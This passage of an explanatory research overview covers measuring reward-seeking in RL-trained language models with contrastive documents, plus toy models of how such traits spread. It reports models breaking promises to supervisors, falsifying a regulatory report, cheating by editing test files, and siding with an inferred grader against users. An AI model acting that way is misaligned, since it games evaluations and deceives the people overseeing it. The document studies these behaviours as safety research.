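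Each experiment therefore trained two copies of the model. The first copy's documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions and users who prefer loops, and the second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half about each party. If $R$ is the share of answers that contain list comprehensions, the result is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers them}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users prefer them})$$

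where the logit of a share is its log-odds. If the copies use list comprehensions in 80% and 50% of answers, the odds are 4 and 1, and $\Delta$ is $\ln 4 - \ln 1 \approx 1.4$. A positive number means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative number that it sides with the users.

The researchers first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, so they knew which party each should favour. They compared that party with three others, including the EU law, on four sets of coding tasks. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the average result favoured the party the model was trained to please. The three exceptions all came from the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way,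 and training it to please users had worked less well than the other two kinds of training.

### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from an RL run of OpenAI's model o3. The checkpoints ranged from early to late in the run, which aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every combination of party pair, style and direction, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

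They expected RL to increase reward-seeking, because following the grader earns reward in almost any task. On average, the later checkpoints did side more with the grader against users, leadership and the EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on short Python exercises, but results were mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks, including one of longer programming exercises.

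The researchers next predicted that a late checkpoint's honesty would also depend more on its beliefs about the grader. They tested this with a task in which the model needs a supervisor's permission to edit a file. To get permission, the model must promise never to use the editing tool, which it needs to finish the task. One copy of the model had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

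| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The prediction was right, and it held again in a task where the model could falsify a regulatory report. Before training on any documents, the late checkpoint already had a rate close to the 87%, so it behaved much as it did after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task.

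Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with a grader they could cheat. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The researchers expected these models to follow the grader more than the original models did, even on style choices unrelated to cheating. On short Python exercises, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model. Redwood independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had been quicker than Kimi K2.5 to learn to seek reward.

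Most of these rates come from a single round of document training. When the researchers repeated one experiment five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%, although the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. The evidence for a rise during ordinary RL is more uncertain because it comes from one run of one model.

### The attempt on Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji reported trying to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3 and not finding it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published copies from before and after its RL stage, so anyone can compare them. Like the models Redwood trained, it learned from *verifiable rewards*, which a program awards for checkable results such as a correct answer or a passed test.

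The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, whereas Olmo 3 had gone through preference training before RL. Højmark and colleagues compared o3 checkpoints from early and late in RL, while vigji compared Olmo 3 before RL with Olmo 3 after the RL stage was finished. Højmark and colleagues describe their checkpoints only as early or late, so it is hard to say which of them had about as much RL as Olmo 3.

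The amount of training could matter. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports a comparison of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which differ only in that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RL. Olmo 3.1's output mentioned the possibility of being tested about twice as often. Such mentions don't show that a model follows the grader, but the comparison suggests that Olmo's awareness of its situation was still changing when Olmo 3's training ended. Repeating vigji's experiment on Olmo 3.1 would show whether reward-seeking appears with longer training.

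The documents may also have changed Olmo's beliefs less effectively. In early experiments by Højmark and colleagues, models could state the new beliefs when asked but often failed to use them in coding tasks. The researchers had to revise their method several times, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either that it does not seek reward or that the documents did not work well on it. This problem could be large. Kimi K2.5 had learned to cheat its grader but shifted towards the grader by only 15 points, and a similar shift in Olmo would be easy to miss.

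Together, the two results show that a developer can't assume RL on verifiable rewards will measurably increase reward-seeking. They don't show whether Olmo lacked the tendency or the test failed to detect it. If the test detected reward-seeking in a version of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader, the negative result for the ordinary version would be much stronger evidence that it lacked the tendency.

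### Whether a taught belief can stand in for a changed cue

Contrastive documents create a conflict test, because the model believes that the grader and the user have different preferences. When the model is deployed, there may be no grader. With images, conflict tests often poorly predicted what a classifier would do without a cue, and there is no reason to expect better predictions here. A model that follows the grader when the two disagree might still follow the user when it believes there is no grader.

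It is also hard to remove this cue from the input. One late o3 checkpoint, given a short Python exercise, reasoned that the task probably came from RL training and that its code should score well with an automatic grader. It then used the single quotation marks that, according to its documents, the grader preferred. Deleting every mention of grading from the prompt therefore may not remove the model's belief in a grader. A better suppression test might use documents to teach one copy of the model that nobody scores a certain kind of task and another copy that a grader does, while keeping the user's wishes the same.

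Another difference is that a frozen model in use learns about its grader from the prompt or from files it opens, while training on the documents changes the model's weights, which can have side effects. Training on either set of honesty documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty. Comparing two copies cancels any side effect they share, but it can't rule out that the documents changed something else. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models' responses to unrelated prompts before and after document training.

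The researchers ran some tests in which the task itself included information about the grader. In one, the user asked for an odd number, but a note attached to the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint did not follow the user's request. Across these tests, the two o3 checkpoints they examined acted on the grader's preference at nearly the same rate, between 39% and 42%, whereas the document experiments had shown a large difference between early and late checkpoints. The tasks differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a developer should not assume that a rise measured with documents will be as large when a model finds the information for itself.

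### Why a trait spreads during training

The document experiments measure a tendency after training has produced it. To forecast that tendency, a developer would need to know how RL makes some traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to replace qualitative arguments about these pressures with quantities researchers can compare. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on several RL pipelines and models.

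*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) breaks down a trait's growth using the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. Let $s$ be how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let $w$ be how many times more likely the model is to give that answer after a training step than before it. The change in the trait's average level is

$$\Delta\bar s = \operatorname{Cov}(w, s) + \operatorname{E}[w\,\Delta s]$$

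The first term, *selection*, is the covariance of $w$ and $s$. It is positive when answers that show the trait become more likely. The second, *transmission*, covers changes in how strongly the same answer shows the trait. If the trait is the presence of a certain word, transmission is zero, because a given answer either contains the word or doesn't. If the trait is a pattern of activity inside the model, the same answer may produce a different pattern after the weights change.

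Suppose a model writes 100 programs, and 40 pass their tests. Of those 40, 30 contain explanatory comments, compared with 20 of the 60 that fail. Half of the programs therefore have comments. Training then makes each passing program 1.5 times as likely and each failing one two-thirds as likely:

| | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, with comments | 30% | 45% |
| Passes, no comments | 10% | 15% |
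| Fails, with comments | 20% | 13.3% |
| Fails, no comments | 40% | 26.7% |

The share of programs with comments rises from 50% to 58.3%, entirely through selection. The grader doesn't check for comments, but they happened to be more common in programs that passed. Reasoning about the grader could spread in the same way if it happens to accompany successful answers.

*Trait Hitchhiking* includes an experiment that tracked internal features while a model learned to solve school maths problems. The researchers froze the part of the model that produced these features, so transmission was zero and only selection could change their average levels. The Price equation accurately accounted for the changes over 20 training steps, but it is an identity that holds for any change once all its terms are known. A feature's initial correlation with reward came closer to a forecast. It tended to indicate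 whether the feature would become more or less common, but was a less reliable guide to how much the feature would change.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a forecast that a developer can make before RL starts. The forecast combines a behaviour's initial frequency with its selective advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds that of the alternatives, in standard deviations among answers to the same prompt. It worked better than initial frequency alone. The report compares predicted and actual reward gains across 318 training runs, and finds that the method accurately predicted how changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

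The forecast uses an equation similar to the replicator equation from population genetics. In the simplest version of that equation, the log-odds of a behaviour with a constant advantage rise by the same amount in every batch of training. If they rise by 0.1 per batch, a behaviour that starts in 1% of answers reaches 50% after about 46 batches, and one that starts in 10% reaches 50% after about 22.

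This approach needs a difference in reward, and following the grader often earns exactly as much as following the user. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines this case. It gives each motive its own adjustable number, and training changes that number in proportion to

$$p\,(r - \bar r)$$

where $p$ is how often the model acts on the motive, $r$ is the reward that the motive earns and $\bar r$ is the average reward. If two motives earn the same reward, the more common one gets the larger update, so its lead grows.

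Suppose a model starts by following the grader in 20% of its attempts and the user in 10%, and both kinds of attempt always succeed. The other 70% fail. Under this rule, by the time training has reduced failures to 1%, the model follows the grader in about 92.5% of attempts and the user in 6.5%. Under the simplest replicator equation, the ratio would have stayed at two to one. Two reasonable descriptions of the same training therefore give very different forecasts, even when the developer knows the starting point exactly.

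Chance also affects the outcome, because real training uses a limited number of sampled answers. In the toy model's simulations, runs that began with two equally common and equally rewarded behaviours could end up dominated by either one. A developer also can't tell how common each motive is at the start by watching the model work, because both lead to the same successful answers. Contrastive documents might give a rough estimate of each motive's share before RL begins.

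### Why variety might favour the grader

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied RL favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be practised up to 10,000 times. If they are split evenly over 100 environments, each such trick can be practised at most 100 times, while a strategy that carries over completely could still benefit from all 10,000 attempts.

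An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, makes a similar prediction. In each environment, the trained model either reasons about the reward or uses a local strategy, and it can get better at both. In a single environment, it can end up reasoning about the reward if that works better from the start or improves quickly enough to catch up. With more environments, learning in one also helps in others, especially similar ones.

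In the toy model, the gains from practice in different environments add up. If practice in one environment is worth 10% as much in every other, a skill practised equally in 11 environments improves twice as fast in each as it would in one environment alone. With 101 environments, it improves 11 times as fast. Local strategies gain less if they carry over less well. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to overtake them. In the simulations, this relationship was nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in initial reward-seeking multiplied the number of environments needed by about the same factor.

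*Physics of RL* makes its prediction for models trained until they stop improving, while van der Weij and colleagues make theirs for a fixed amount of total compute. If a developer adds environments and also trains for longer, it would be unclear whether the variety or the amount of training caused a rise in reward-seeking.

*Physics of RL* also makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that every attempt is one of two kinds. The second, which the post calls "probably pretty unrealistic", is that a model that gets better at a task through a local strategy gets no better at it when reasoning about reward. If those skills did carry over, reward-seeking would be more likely to win, because the model could use what it had learned through local strategies.

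A commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between environments, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied environments should favour any widely useful skill, including those developers want. Whether they favour reward-seeking more than, say, careful reading of the user's request depends on how well each works and how far each carries over, and the toy model takes these quantities as given.

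Measuring them would require training models for the purpose. *Physics of RL* proposes giving a language model a known tendency to reason about reward, running RL in each environment separately to see how quickly that reasoning spreads, and then training on groups of environments. The results of the single-environment runs would be used to forecast the group runs. Testing with contrastive documents would then show whether models trained on more environments follow the grader more often, including models whose written reasoning never mentions it.
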